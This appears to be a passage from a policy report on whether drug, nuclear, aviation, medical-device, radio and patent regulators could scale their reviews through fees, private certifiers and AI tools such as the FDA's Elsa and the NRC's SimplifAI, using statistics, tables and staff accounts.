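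The medians that the Chamber gave in October 2026 show no obvious slowdown in reviews since the 2025 staff cuts, but they leave out applications still under review, and a slowdown would take a while to appear in them. Some of the harm from turnover would not appear in review times. BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* reports that over the past two years the FDA has reversed guidance its previous leaders gave to companies working on rare diseases. Some recommendations changed again after two senior officials left in spring 2026. A company that designed a trial around the old advice might have to run another one, and the new trial could take longer than the review.

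The next agreement will cover fiscal years 2028 to 2032. The FDA published a draft in August 2026, took comments until 16 October, and must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027 (Mondaq, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, 2026). Under the agreement, the FDA would publish hiring data every quarter. During the negotiations, it also agreed to use certain set-aside funds only to hire and keep review staff (Al-Faruque, *PDUFA VIII*, 2026). The draft would add a fee for some applications to extend the use of an approved drug (Mondaq, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026).

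Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, describes the FDA's fee agreement as "lighter on hiring" for the first time in thirty years. Five-year agreements suit slow growth, but if applications doubled every year, they would increase 32-fold during one agreement, and the FDA would depend almost entirely on the yearly workload adjustment to keep up.

### The backlog of generic drugs

Generic drugs, which are copies of drugs no longer protected by patents, also need FDA approval. Their makers paid no user fees until 2012, when more than 2,500 applications were waiting. Under a law passed that year, the industry agreed to pay about $300 million a year in return for faster reviews.

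GAO, the congressional audit office, found in 2017 that the first round of review took 26 months on average for generic-drug applications submitted in fiscal year 2013 and about 14 months for those submitted in 2015. Many companies then had to correct something and apply again, so approval took longer. At the end of 2016, the FDA had collected but not yet spent about $174 million in generic-drug fees.

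This is the clearest case of fees helping a regulator catch up with a backlog. But the new money mainly multiplied the regulator's capacity once, which was enough because applications did not keep multiplying. If the surge had continued, the industry would have had to agree to much higher payments every year.

Governments may also want to use fees for other purposes. The draft generic-drug agreement for 2028 to 2032 would reduce or waive fees for some factories in the United States, according to Holland & Knight's *FDA Releases Draft GDUFA, PDUFA Commitment Letters* (2026). Discounts like these mean higher fees for other companies or less money for reviews.

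### Deadlines and drug safety

In return for drug companies' fees, the FDA promised to decide 90% of standard applications within 12 months, later shortened to 10, and 90% of priority applications within six. If it missed these targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees. Such deadlines might push reviewers to approve some drugs too hastily.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn looked for evidence of this in a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They counted how many drugs in each group the FDA or the manufacturer later withdrew for safety reasons, and how many received a black-box warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label.

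The FDA disputed the data. A deputy director of its drug centre said the agency had tried and failed to confirm the numbers, according to In Vivo Blog's *FDA's Roadside Bombs and Insurgents* (2008). Carpenter admitted that the study had missed four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. He published corrected figures, which KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*. He then extended the data by two years, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*.

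| Version of the data | Approved just before a deadline: share with safety problems | Other drugs: share with safety problems | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 14% | 3% | 4.7 |
| Corrected, drugs approved 1993–2005 | 15% | 5% | 3.0 |
| Extended to 2007 | 20% | 9.7% | 2.1 |

The ratio fell with each revision, although the gap stayed at 10 or 11 percentage points. In the corrected version, about 13 of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had problems, as did about 11 of the 226 approved at other times. With so few problem drugs, reclassifying a handful could change the result considerably.

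Carpenter and colleagues (2012) first tested whether deadlines affected when drugs were approved, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen almost twelvefold. Drugs submitted before the deadlines existed showed no such peak, so the deadlines almost certainly caused it.

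The study then examined the safety of 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease each drug treated, how new the drug was, when the company applied and how many of the company's earlier drugs had been approved. The odds of a later black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline, and the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues suggested that the FDA, rushing to finish, spent too little time on the drugs' labels and risk-management plans.

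Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study had data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and adjusted for more differences between the drugs, they found the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also answered the 2008 study on the agency's behalf.

Cohen and colleagues found a similar rush where there was no formal deadline. About 15% of US drug approvals came in December, nearly twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before major holidays. Drugs approved at these times went on to have more reported side effects, including more deaths. The drugs approved in December did not seem to be more complicated, and companies had not timed their applications to get December approvals.

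Reviewers also approved an especially large number of drugs in December when they had approved few earlier in the year, and drugs approved in those months had even more reported side effects. This suggests that workload affects how carefully reviewers decide. But the side-effect data depend on what doctors, patients and manufacturers report, and Cohen and colleagues could not measure how much patients gained from getting the drugs sooner.

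Deadlines clearly change when the FDA approves drugs. The evidence that they make approved drugs less safe is weaker, though the similar pattern in December makes this effect more plausible. If applications grew faster than the staff, more reviews would be unfinished as their deadlines approached, and reviewers would have to look less closely or turn down applications they might have approved with more time. The Chamber already complains that the FDA rejects too many applications that it later approves. According to Psychiatric Times, the 2008 study recommended relying more on staff and less on deadlines, which its authors thought would keep reviews just as fast. That approach works only if the agency can hire enough people.

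### Reactor reviews billed by the hour

The NRC has to recover about 100% of its yearly budget, apart from certain excluded costs, from applicants and the companies it regulates, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). It charges existing plants annual fees and bills for staff time at $337 an hour. At that rate, the FAA's 200,000 hours on the Boeing 787 would have cost Boeing about $67 million.

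The NRC's hourly billing links income to workload more closely than the drug fees do. But Congress decides the budget first, and the NRC then sets fees to recover it. If review work doubled and the budget stayed the same, applicants would pay more of the total and existing plants less, and the NRC still could not hire more staff.

Two recent changes weaken the link between fee income and workload. The 2024 ADVANCE Act gave the NRC more freedom to recruit specialists and pay them more, and it lowered the hourly rate for companies developing advanced reactors. That rate is now $154, according to the NRC. The discount makes it easier for small companies to apply, but the reduced rate is less than half the normal one, so the NRC needs more money from elsewhere as it receives more of these applications.

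The other change, which took effect on 17 August 2026, sets a fixed cap on the fees for each review. Once a review reaches its cap, the NRC can no longer bill for extra hours like those that NuScale's design changes caused. Applicants can plan their costs better, but they also have less reason to submit a finished design.

The caps are meant to enforce deadlines, according to Power Magazine. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set fixed deadlines for its decisions, including 18 months for an application to build and operate a new reactor (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). NuScale's design review, a somewhat different procedure, took 42 months.

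Doing 42 months of work in 18 takes more than twice as many reviewers at once, but they finish sooner and can start on another application. Over many applications, the total staff required depends on how many arrive each year and how many hours each one takes, whatever the deadline. A tight deadline does require more spare capacity, because even a short queue can make the agency miss it.

The order also gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to rewrite its regulations. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reports that officials said in March 2026 they were on target. Power Magazine later counted five of 27 planned rules as finalised and seven more as proposed. By 1 September, the NRC was still writing some rules that it no longer listed under the order, which the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*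 (2026) put in a separate category.

Staffing may be harder to fix than the rules. The same order required the NRC to reduce its staff as it reorganised, but allowed teams that license new reactors to grow. Moving people into those teams could help quickly, but only if they have the right expertise. If experienced reviewers leave during the reorganisation, the NRC will also have fewer people to train their replacements.

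### Aircraft reviews paid for by Congress

The FAA pays for certification out of money Congress appropriates each year, some of it from taxes on air tickets and fuel. Revenue from those taxes may rise as people fly more, but each application to certify a new design adds to the FAA's work without increasing its funding.

Aircraft makers could probably afford the fees. A bill of $67 million, spread over the 1,555 Boeing 737 MAX 10s on order when the FAA approved that model, would come to about $43,000 per plane, a tiny part of an airliner's price. Fees would help only if Congress let the FAA spend them on hiring more reviewers.

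An advantage of public funding is that an agency has less reason to worry about displeasing companies when it doesn't depend on their fees. But the deadline disputes are not evidence that fees make agencies more willing to approve applications. The drug fees came with both deadlines and more staff, and the studies mostly tested the deadlines.

### The supply of specialists

If fees covered the full cost of every review and Congress let regulators spend all of the money, review budgets could grow with the number of applications. The FDA expected to spend $680 million on new drug reviews in 2008, about half of it from fees, according to KFF Health News. If applications doubled every year for ten years, that budget would grow to about $700 billion a year. The cost per application would stay the same, so companies could pay it as long as their products were still worth as much.

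Finding reviewers would be much harder. This table shows the factor by which a regulator's staff would have to grow if each application always took the same number of hours. The last column starts from the FDA drug centre's 2,395 employees in 2005, not all of whom were reviewers.

| Growth in applications | Staff needed after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Drug centre after 10 years |
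|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times | 3,900 |
| 30% a year | 3.7 times | 14 times | 190 times | 33,000 |
| Doubling every year | 32 times | 1,024 times | About 1 million times | 2.5 million |

Higher pay could attract toxicologists, statisticians and engineers from other employers. If AI took over much of the research in companies, many of their specialists might also be free to become reviewers. But once a regulator had hired everyone willing and able to do the work, its review staff could grow only as fast as new people learned to do it.

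Experienced reviewers have to do much of that teaching. If it takes two years to train a reviewer, and each experienced reviewer trains one recruit at a time, the staff can at best double every two years. That would be fast enough for applications growing 30% a year. But if applications doubled every year, the wait would lengthen by about six months each year. To keep up, every experienced reviewer would have to train three recruits at once for as long as the growth lasted, which would leave little time for reviewing applications.

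Even modest turnover greatly slows an agency's growth. If a tenth of the staff, including trainees, left each year, an agency with one recruit per experienced reviewer would grow about 27% a year instead of 41%. It would fall slightly behind applications growing at 30% a year, however much companies paid in fees.

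## Delegating review to private certifiers

A regulator that cannot train reviewers fast enough can delegate reviews to private certifiers. The regulator writes the rules, accredits certifiers to apply them, and audits their work. Applicants choose a certifier and pay it directly. Depending on the system, the certifier either issues the approval itself or recommends that the regulator issue it.

Delegating review to private certifiers avoids some of the obstacles to public hiring, because no legislature has to approve a private certifier's budget. A certifier with too many applications can raise its prices and hire more staff, and high prices attract competitors. If a new competitor needed two years to hire staff and gain accreditation, capacity would lag demand by two years, but approvals could still grow as fast as applications. How well such a market works depends heavily on what the certifiers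 have to do.

### Radio equipment in the United States

Phones, Wi-Fi routers and baby monitors all emit radio waves, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes sure they don't interfere with other equipment. Private companies called telecommunication certification bodies issue the approvals. Since 2015 the FCC has accepted applications itself only in a few exceptional cases, according to Compliance Testing, one of these companies. To become a certification body, a company needs accreditation under an international standard for certifiers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, then designates it and the FCC recognises it, according to NIST's *Designation Requirements for U.S. Federal Communications Commission (FCC) Telecommunications Certification Bodies (TCBs)*.

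In 2025, 18 active private certifiers issued 43,131 certifications, according to *KL-Certification Ranks First in FCC TCB Data for 2025* (2026), a count of FCC records by the compliance firm IB-Lenhardt. That is an average of about 2,400 each, though the five largest issued almost half of the total. The certifiers issued 5,839 in December, 62% more than in an average month. IB-Lenhardt attributes the December peak to year-end product launches, but some of it may have been a backlog from that autumn's government shutdown. The shutdown distorted the October figure, evidently because private certifiers still need the agency to be open.

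The count shows that the system handles a large volume, but not how it would cope if applications doubled every year.

### Aircraft in the United States

The FAA delegates review work to the manufacturers themselves. Under Organization Designation Authorization, a programme the FAA created in 2005, a company such as Boeing selects some of its own employees to check designs and approve documents on the agency's behalf.

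AVweb's *FAA Doesn't Do Most Aircraft Certification Work* reports, citing GAO, that manufacturers do more than 90% of the certification work on new aircraft and parts. An earlier GAO figure, also more than 90%, covered a much wider group of nearly 13,400 individuals and about 180 organisations in 18 programmes, including the doctors who examine pilots (AIN, 2007). The share for aircraft design alone could be quite different, but it is clearly large.

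In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA had known too little about the planes' flight-control software to assess it independently. Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA must now approve each person an airliner manufacturer newly selects for delegated work. It must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates decisions on a critical design feature. The law penalizes managers who interfere with employees doing delegated work.

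These limits keep FAA staff involved in the newest and most difficult parts of a design, where specialists are scarcest. In July 2025, two FAA certification branches needed eight more people with electric propulsion experience, according to AIN (2026). Officials said this was not slowing certification. But of 23 electric projects, only Joby's and Archer's aircraft had received the special airworthiness criteria they need, and GAO (2026) reports that no crewed electric aircraft had a type certificate by March 2026.

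### Medical devices in the European Union

In the EU, the manufacturer of a pacemaker or a hip implant applies to a notified body, usually a private company, which a national authority has designated to assess devices. After several scandals over unsafe devices, the EU adopted stricter rules in 2017 (European Parliament, 2024). The rules required more clinical evidence and raised the standards for notified bodies, all of which needed a new designation. Devices already on sale got no permanent exemption, according to Mondaq's *The EU Medical Device Shake‑Up* (2026), so thousands of existing products joined new ones in the queue.

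Only 18 bodies had a designation in 2020, three years after the EU adopted the rules. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from the bodies' trade association, counts 42 in 2023. By February 2026 there were 52, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which gives these running totals:

| Date | Applications so far | Certificates so far | Difference |
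|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 | 1,616 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 6,130 |
| February 2024 | 20,424 | 6,978 | 13,446 |
| June 2025 | 32,920 | 14,831 | 18,089 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 14,888 |

(The number of applications fell slightly at the end because a few bodies changed how they count.) The difference is only a rough guide to the backlog because bodies refused some applications, companies withdrew others, one application can lead to several certificates, and 9,724 applications were for changes to existing certificates.

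The bodies issued about 5,800 certificates in the year to February 2026, 12% more than in the year before. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued* reports that certificates from Team-NB's members doubled in 2024 and rose 45% in 2025. These figures also appear to be running totals. If so, the members issued about 5,600 new certificates in 2024 and 5,200 in 2025. Output had grown rapidly from a very low base, but it was by then growing slowly at best.

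Most certifiers take 13 to 18 months to certify a company's quality system after the contract is signed. When a product also needs its own certificate, 51% of certifiers take 13 to 18 months and another 41% take longer. Signing the contract takes less than two months in about two-thirds of cases.

By late 2022 the system was heading for a serious shortage of approved devices. More than 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire, according to *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (McCarty, 2022), and notified bodies had issued fewer than 2,000 new ones. In 2023 the EU extended the transition from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. To qualify, manufacturers generally had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024. Applications rose by more than 5,500 between February and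 June 2024, the largest increase between any two surveys.

The extension kept existing devices on sale while their manufacturers waited for review. A new device had no certificate to extend, so its manufacturer had to wait for the same reviewers before selling it.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader reform. It would put some devices in lower risk classes, reduce routine audits to one every two years and replace the fixed five-year certificate with continuing reviews based on risk, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). EU governments had not agreed a position by June 2026, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* (2026). The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The committee also wants some product updates to be exempt from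 full reassessment, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, after which it could start negotiating with the governments.

Ending five-year renewals could free a lot of capacity at today's growth rates. If every device stayed on sale and each renewal took a full review, a regulator whose new approvals grew 5% a year would handle 3.6 renewals for every new approval. That ratio would fall to about 0.4 at 30% growth, and to 0.03 if new approvals doubled every year, because nearly all devices would be less than five years old. The reform would therefore free little capacity during a very fast surge.

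Notified bodies have warned that the MDR/IVDR proposals would increase risks to public health (Yeo, 2026, *EU Notified Bodies Say MDR/IVDR Proposals Would Carry Increased Risk*). They know the work better than almost anyone, but they would also lose paid reviews.

### Why radio approvals scaled better

An average notified body issued about 110 certificates in the year to February 2026, about a twentieth of the number of approvals from an average US radio certifier. Much of the difference comes from the kind of work each does. An accredited laboratory has to test every radio product that needs certification, and the certifier checks the results against the FCC's rules. The FCC's *Requirements for Telecommunication Certification Bodies* (2020), a similar set of rules for telephone equipment, normally requires testing only one sample of each product. Two competent certifiers should nearly always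 reach the same answer, and a new employee can learn to apply a numerical limit fairly quickly.

A notified body has to judge whether the clinical evidence for a device is good enough, and manufacturers often don't know what will satisfy it. Only 14 of the 52 bodies said more than half of the submissions they received were complete. In an earlier survey, manufacturers accounted for 58% of the time the process took and notified bodies for 42%, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* (2025). More reviewers could shorten only the notified bodies' share, unless they also had time to help manufacturers prepare better files.

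Accreditation has been slow to add capacity for devices. The number of notified bodies was still rising eight years after the EU adopted the new rules, and most are small. Of Team-NB's 41 members, 33 had each issued fewer than 300 certificates by the end of 2025. A designation covers only certain kinds of device, and the most common reason for refusing an application, at 30%, was that the device fell outside the body's designation. Lack of resources accounted for only about 6%, but a notified body with a backlog can make applicants wait without refusing them.

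Reviewing medical devices also requires scarcer experts. A notified body can offer higher pay than a government agency, but it competes with manufacturers and other notified bodies for the same clinicians and engineers, so higher pay adds few experts until new ones finish training. The FAA's system partly avoids this problem because each manufacturer supplies engineers who already know the design.

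The comparison is a little unfair because the device system had to reassess existing products while it was still designating its reviewers. A radio system that suddenly had to recertify every router and phone might have developed a backlog too. Standard tests also exist only for products that someone has worked out how to test. The 787's composite fuselage, for example, needed special conditions. If AI produced many unfamiliar products, the regulator could spend more time writing tests than applying them.

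### Conflicts of interest

A company that chooses and pays its own reviewer has a reason to pick a lenient one. A drug company also pays the FDA, but it cannot take its application to a competing agency. By being strict, private certifiers can lose business, and a manufacturer's own employees who review its products may risk their careers.

Regulators try to deal with this partly by separating certifiers from applicants. A manufacturer cannot be a US radio certification body. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2025) requires certifiers and laboratories to disclose every ownership stake of 5% or more and confirm that no prohibited entity controls them. The FCC will withdraw recognition from any that give false information. These rules address ownership, but certifiers still depend on fees from the companies whose products they approve.

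Aircraft manufacturers' employees have no such separation, so the FAA relies more on supervision. AVweb reports that Boeing has paid fines for falsifying certification paperwork, and that the NTSB blamed weak FAA guidance and oversight for a missed critical safety test of the 787's battery. AVweb's *GAO Criticizes FAA Designee Program* reports that GAO found no systematic safety problems in the FAA's wider use of outside examiners, but this is only mildly reassuring because the FAA had evaluated just six of its 18 programmes in seven years.

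Certifiers may also be more careful if injured people can sue them. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while a German notified body was certifying its quality system. French courts found the notified body negligent in 2021, eleven years after France took the implants off the market. Such a long delay weakens the deterrent, and so does the chance that a disaster will cost far more than the certifier owns.

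### Whether oversight becomes the limit

Even if private certifiers did nearly all of the reviewing, the regulator would still have to check their work. If it re-examined one approval in ten, as carefully as in a full review, its staff could support ten times as many approvals. But this is a one-time gain, and applications that doubled every year would use it up in 3.3 years. After that, the regulator would have to check a smaller share of approvals or let the size of its staff limit their number.

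Checking a smaller share is reasonable if the aim is to find careless certifiers. An auditor who examines 300 randomly chosen approvals from one certifier and finds no serious errors can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The result is almost as reliable for a certifier with 300,000 approvals as for one with 3,000. The auditing workload therefore depends mainly on the number of certifiers and need not grow much if existing ones issue more approvals.

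But this kind of audit would probably miss a rare, disastrous mistake. If one approval in 10,000 had a fatal flaw, a random sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including a flawed approval. The regulator can correct the mistake later if a baby monitor interferes with a neighbour's radio, but it would want to examine every new flight-control system for an airliner. That work grows with the number of new designs.

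Agencies have struggled to staff even their current oversight. An inspector general's report in the 2016 *Audit Reports* found that the FAA had no comprehensive way to determine how many people it needed to oversee its delegated organisations. Its staffing model left out detailed data on company size, type of work and project complexity. GAO suggested charging outside examiners fees to help fund better supervision, but the FAA cannot introduce new fees without permission from Congress. Private money can therefore pay for more certifiers while the budget for supervising them stays the same.

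## AI tools inside regulatory agencies

Software could do some of the review work that regulators cannot find enough people for. Once a program can do a task, an agency can run as many copies as it can pay for, and no copy needs two years of training. The added capacity depends on how much of a review the software can do. By late 2026, agencies were using AI mostly to find and summarise documents.

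### The tasks in a review

The FDA's Elsa and the NRC's SimplifAI are chatbots built on large language models. Staff use them for only some parts of a review.

| Task | Who or what did it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Checking that an application is complete | Mostly staff; the NRC planned to add AI during 2026 |
| Searching guidance, past decisions and the application itself | Staff with AI tools |
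| Summarising and drafting | Staff with AI tools |
| Re-running the applicant's analyses | Staff; Elsa can analyse data and draw charts |
| Judging whether the evidence is good enough | Staff |
| Signing the decision | Staff |

At a 2026 conference, FDA official Steven Musser explained why people still have to judge evidence. The agency's AI tools might report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without assessing the quality of the studies. Their answers can also change from one query to the next, according to *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, an account of the event by the law firm Skadden. More capable models may well do better than the tools the FDA had at the time.

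### The limit set by the human share

Suppose software speeds up a share p of the work s-fold and reviewers do the rest as before. A review that used to take one unit of staff time now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so the number of reviews the same staff can finish rises by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share of work the software speeds up (p) | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant | How long the instant version lasts if applications double every year |
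|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times | 1 year |
| 70% | 1.5 times | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 1.7 years |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times | 3.3 years |
| 99% | 2.0 times | 9.2 times | 100 times | 6.6 years |

With p at 70%, throughput can rise at most 3.3-fold, however fast the software gets. FDA officials said at the same conference that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information for a review. Making all of that gathering instant would at most double each reviewer's output.

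The speed-up, s, should also account for the time people spend checking the result. If a program takes a minute to draft a summary that would take a person ten hours, and a reviewer then needs four hours to verify it, s is about 2.5, not 600.

Each row of the table is a one-time multiplier, but for capacity to keep up with applications, the human hours per application have to keep falling. If applications doubled every year and staff grew 5% a year, those hours would have to fall by almost half every year. After ten years, a review like the Boeing 787's, which took FAA specialists 200,000 hours, would have to take them only about 320.

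### Elsa at the FDA

The FDA launched its AI tool, Elsa, for all staff in June 2025. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said that tasks which used to take days now took minutes, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA launches “Elsa” AI tool to aid drug approvals*. He was describing individual tasks, and a reviewer who saves two days on a summary may still have to wait weeks for a company to answer a question.

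From the start, some staff found Elsa accurate and helpful in their daily work, while others got wrong answers (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*). In July 2025, three employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that did not exist or had misrepresented real ones. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one source said, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. Another employee told CNN that having to be extra vigilant wasted a lot of time, Futurism reports. Elsa also could not access many of the documents reviewers need to judge a drug or device, according to NBC Palm Springs (2025).

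Makary replied that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa. The agency's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, conceded that Elsa could "potentially hallucinate", like other language models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*. NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* reports that Makary also said most staff were using it to organise their work, such as by finding studies or summarising meetings.

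Accounts from a few anonymous employees are not enough to show how common the errors were, and the FDA has since upgraded Elsa. But even rare errors take a lot of time to catch. If one reference in fifty is false, a reviewer has to look up all fifty to find it.

In December 2025 the FDA gave its staff AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps, for tasks that include premarket reviews and inspections. More than 70% of staff were already using the AI tool Elsa, according to agency figures in *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees* (Mendez, 2025). High adoption doesn't necessarily mean much faster reviews. Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews* reports that a spokesperson called the agents "exploratory" and said they did not make regulatory decisions.

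The FDA released Elsa 4.0 on 6 May 2026 (FDA, 2026). It also merged more than 40 sources of application data into one platform and began connecting that platform to Elsa, so that staff would no longer have to upload documents by hand. This should fix much of the access problem employees had complained about. The FDA said that experts verify all inputs, analysis and outputs, but its announcement included no figures for hours saved or decision times.

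Decision times would be hard to interpret in any case, because the FDA was also short of staff. After the 2025 cuts, it still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Time saved by Elsa, the agency's AI tool, could have offset some of the lost labour without making any review faster. The FDA also works to deadlines, so reviewers may spend spare hours on closer review and still decide on the same day.

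The project's leaders, including Makary and Walsh, have since left. The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority, but a project can easily lose momentum after its leaders leave. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes uncertainty about who is now in charge of the project.

### Reactor licensing and patent search

SimplifAI, which the NRC launched in August 2025, answers questions using the agency's own documents. Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* describes a version that helps staff review requests to run an existing reactor at higher power. This version uses selected documents and prepared prompts so that reviewers can trace its answers. The NRC's public inventory of AI uses had only four entries in early 2026, compared with nearly 450 at the US health department. According to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than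 its inventory suggests* (2026), the count understates the NRC's activity because the inventory grouped many uses together, but most uses were still pilots.

NRC reviews have become faster, and some officials give AI part of the credit. In June 2026 the agency's chief data officer said AI was shortening reviews, and the headline of Graham (2026), *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, put the reduction at months. But in September the NRC's chief AI officer said the agency was still "exploring" AI in licensing, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*.

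Other changes probably explain most of the improvement so far. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025), by October 2025 the NRC had cut up to eight months from its construction permit schedules by running parts of the review in parallel, managing reviews better and changing how it worked with its advisory committee. One of the fastest reviews was for a sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower is building in Wyoming. The NRC finished its safety evaluation in December 2025, only four months after it launched SimplifAI.

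That review took 18 months, nine fewer than planned, and cost 11% less than budgeted, according to the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*. That cut the wait by a third, but if cost is a fair guide to staff time, the same reviewers could have handled only about 12% more applications. Doing more of the work in parallel shortens a review but frees few staff hours for others. If applications doubled every year, that growth would use up the 12% gain in two months.

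The most striking time savings come from tools that help applicants. In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI tool from the company Everstar had turned an early safety analysis for a gas-cooled reactor into a 208-page chapter of an NRC application in one day, a task that typically takes a team four to six weeks. An expert judged the chapter to be as good as a first draft is expected to be, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). However, the tool sometimes confused the reactor's safety limits with its normal operating ranges, a serious mistake in a licence application. The one-day figure also excludes the time experts need to correct the draft, and the chapter was less than 2% as long as NuScale's 12,000-page application.

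Idaho National Laboratory's *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) gives a better idea of how much effort AI saves after corrections. Experts reviewed an AI-written safety chapter and found it an acceptable first draft. The laboratory expects such drafts to halve the effort of producing a document compared with writing it by hand. It could use only the models available in the government's secure cloud, so newer ones might save more.

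*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) estimates that an AI system could cut the time for a nuclear review by 65% and the regulator's labour by up to 77%. The labour figure matters more for capacity, because a 77% cut would let the same staff handle 4.3 times as many applications, enough for about two years of yearly doubling. These are a developer's estimates. The same presentation also claims savings of almost 1% of US GDP by extending them to all federal paperwork, which assumes that very different kinds of paperwork would benefit equally.

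The NRC is also losing people. A 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 full-time staff. An NRC commissioner told Congress that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC lists SimplifAI partly as a way to preserve what departing staff know. A chatbot can help a new reviewer find a decision from 1995, but the reviewer still has to judge whether that decision applies to a different kind of reactor.

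Patent examiners use AI for a narrower task, finding earlier inventions that resemble the one in an application. The USPTO has given them software that ranks documents by similarity. In October 2025 it also began a pilot in which applicants can pay for an automated search and receive up to ten relevant documents before an examiner starts work. An applicant who sees a near-identical invention on the list can narrow the claims or withdraw. If searching took half of the average 19 hours an examiner spends on an application, and software made it ten times as fast, the examiner could decide 1.8 times as many applications. But Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners with less time grant more weak patents, so the office might do better to use some of the saved hours for more thorough examination.

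### Automatic approval of drone flights

The FAA already lets software approve some drone flights with no person involved. Drone pilots need permission to fly in the controlled airspace around an airport. FAA staff used to review every request by hand, which could take weeks or months. In 2017 the agency began testing the software, called the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC), and extended it nationwide the following year.

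The FAA does the difficult work in advance. It divides the airspace around each airport into a grid, and air traffic staff set a maximum height for each square, from zero near the runways up to 400 feet. They have decided that a small drone below that height will not interfere with other aircraft.

A pilot enters the place, time and height of a flight in an app run by one of several FAA-approved private companies. The software checks the request against the grid and any temporary restrictions, such as those around a wildfire or a presidential visit. If the flight fits, the pilot gets permission within seconds, and the airport's controllers can see where drones may be flying.

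A commercial pilot who wants to fly above a square's limit, but no higher than 400 feet, can send a request through the same system up to 90 days ahead, and an air traffic manager decides whether to approve it. Operations that depart further from the standard rules need a separate waiver from FAA staff.

By the end of 2022 the FAA had approved more than a million requests through LAANC. At ten minutes each, manual review would have taken about 167,000 hours, nearly as many as FAA specialists spent on the 787. Setting the grid also takes staff time, but that time depends on the number of squares and how often they need revising, not on how many people fly.

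The exceptions would still limit growth eventually. If one request in twenty needed a manager, the same number of managers could support twenty times as many requests. That would be a one-time gain unless the FAA found a way to send managers a smaller share, for example by drawing smaller squares with more accurate limits.

LAANC works because staff can answer the same question once for each square instead of for each of thousands of flights. The method is much less suited to an improvement loop, where a new drug, for example, raises a question that nobody has answered yet, than to a replication loop, such as building more reactors to a certified design. The design already specifies the earthquakes and floods it can withstand, so a regulator could automatically check some parts of a site application against those limits. That would shorten a delay that recurs with every new plant.

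### Applications written with AI

Applicants can use the same technology, which could reduce or increase the regulator's work. Everstar's tool listed missing information as it wrote, and Skadden advises companies to run their submissions through AI before filing. If these practices made applications more complete, they could save reviewers a great deal of time, as the NuScale review and the EU's device reviews suggest.

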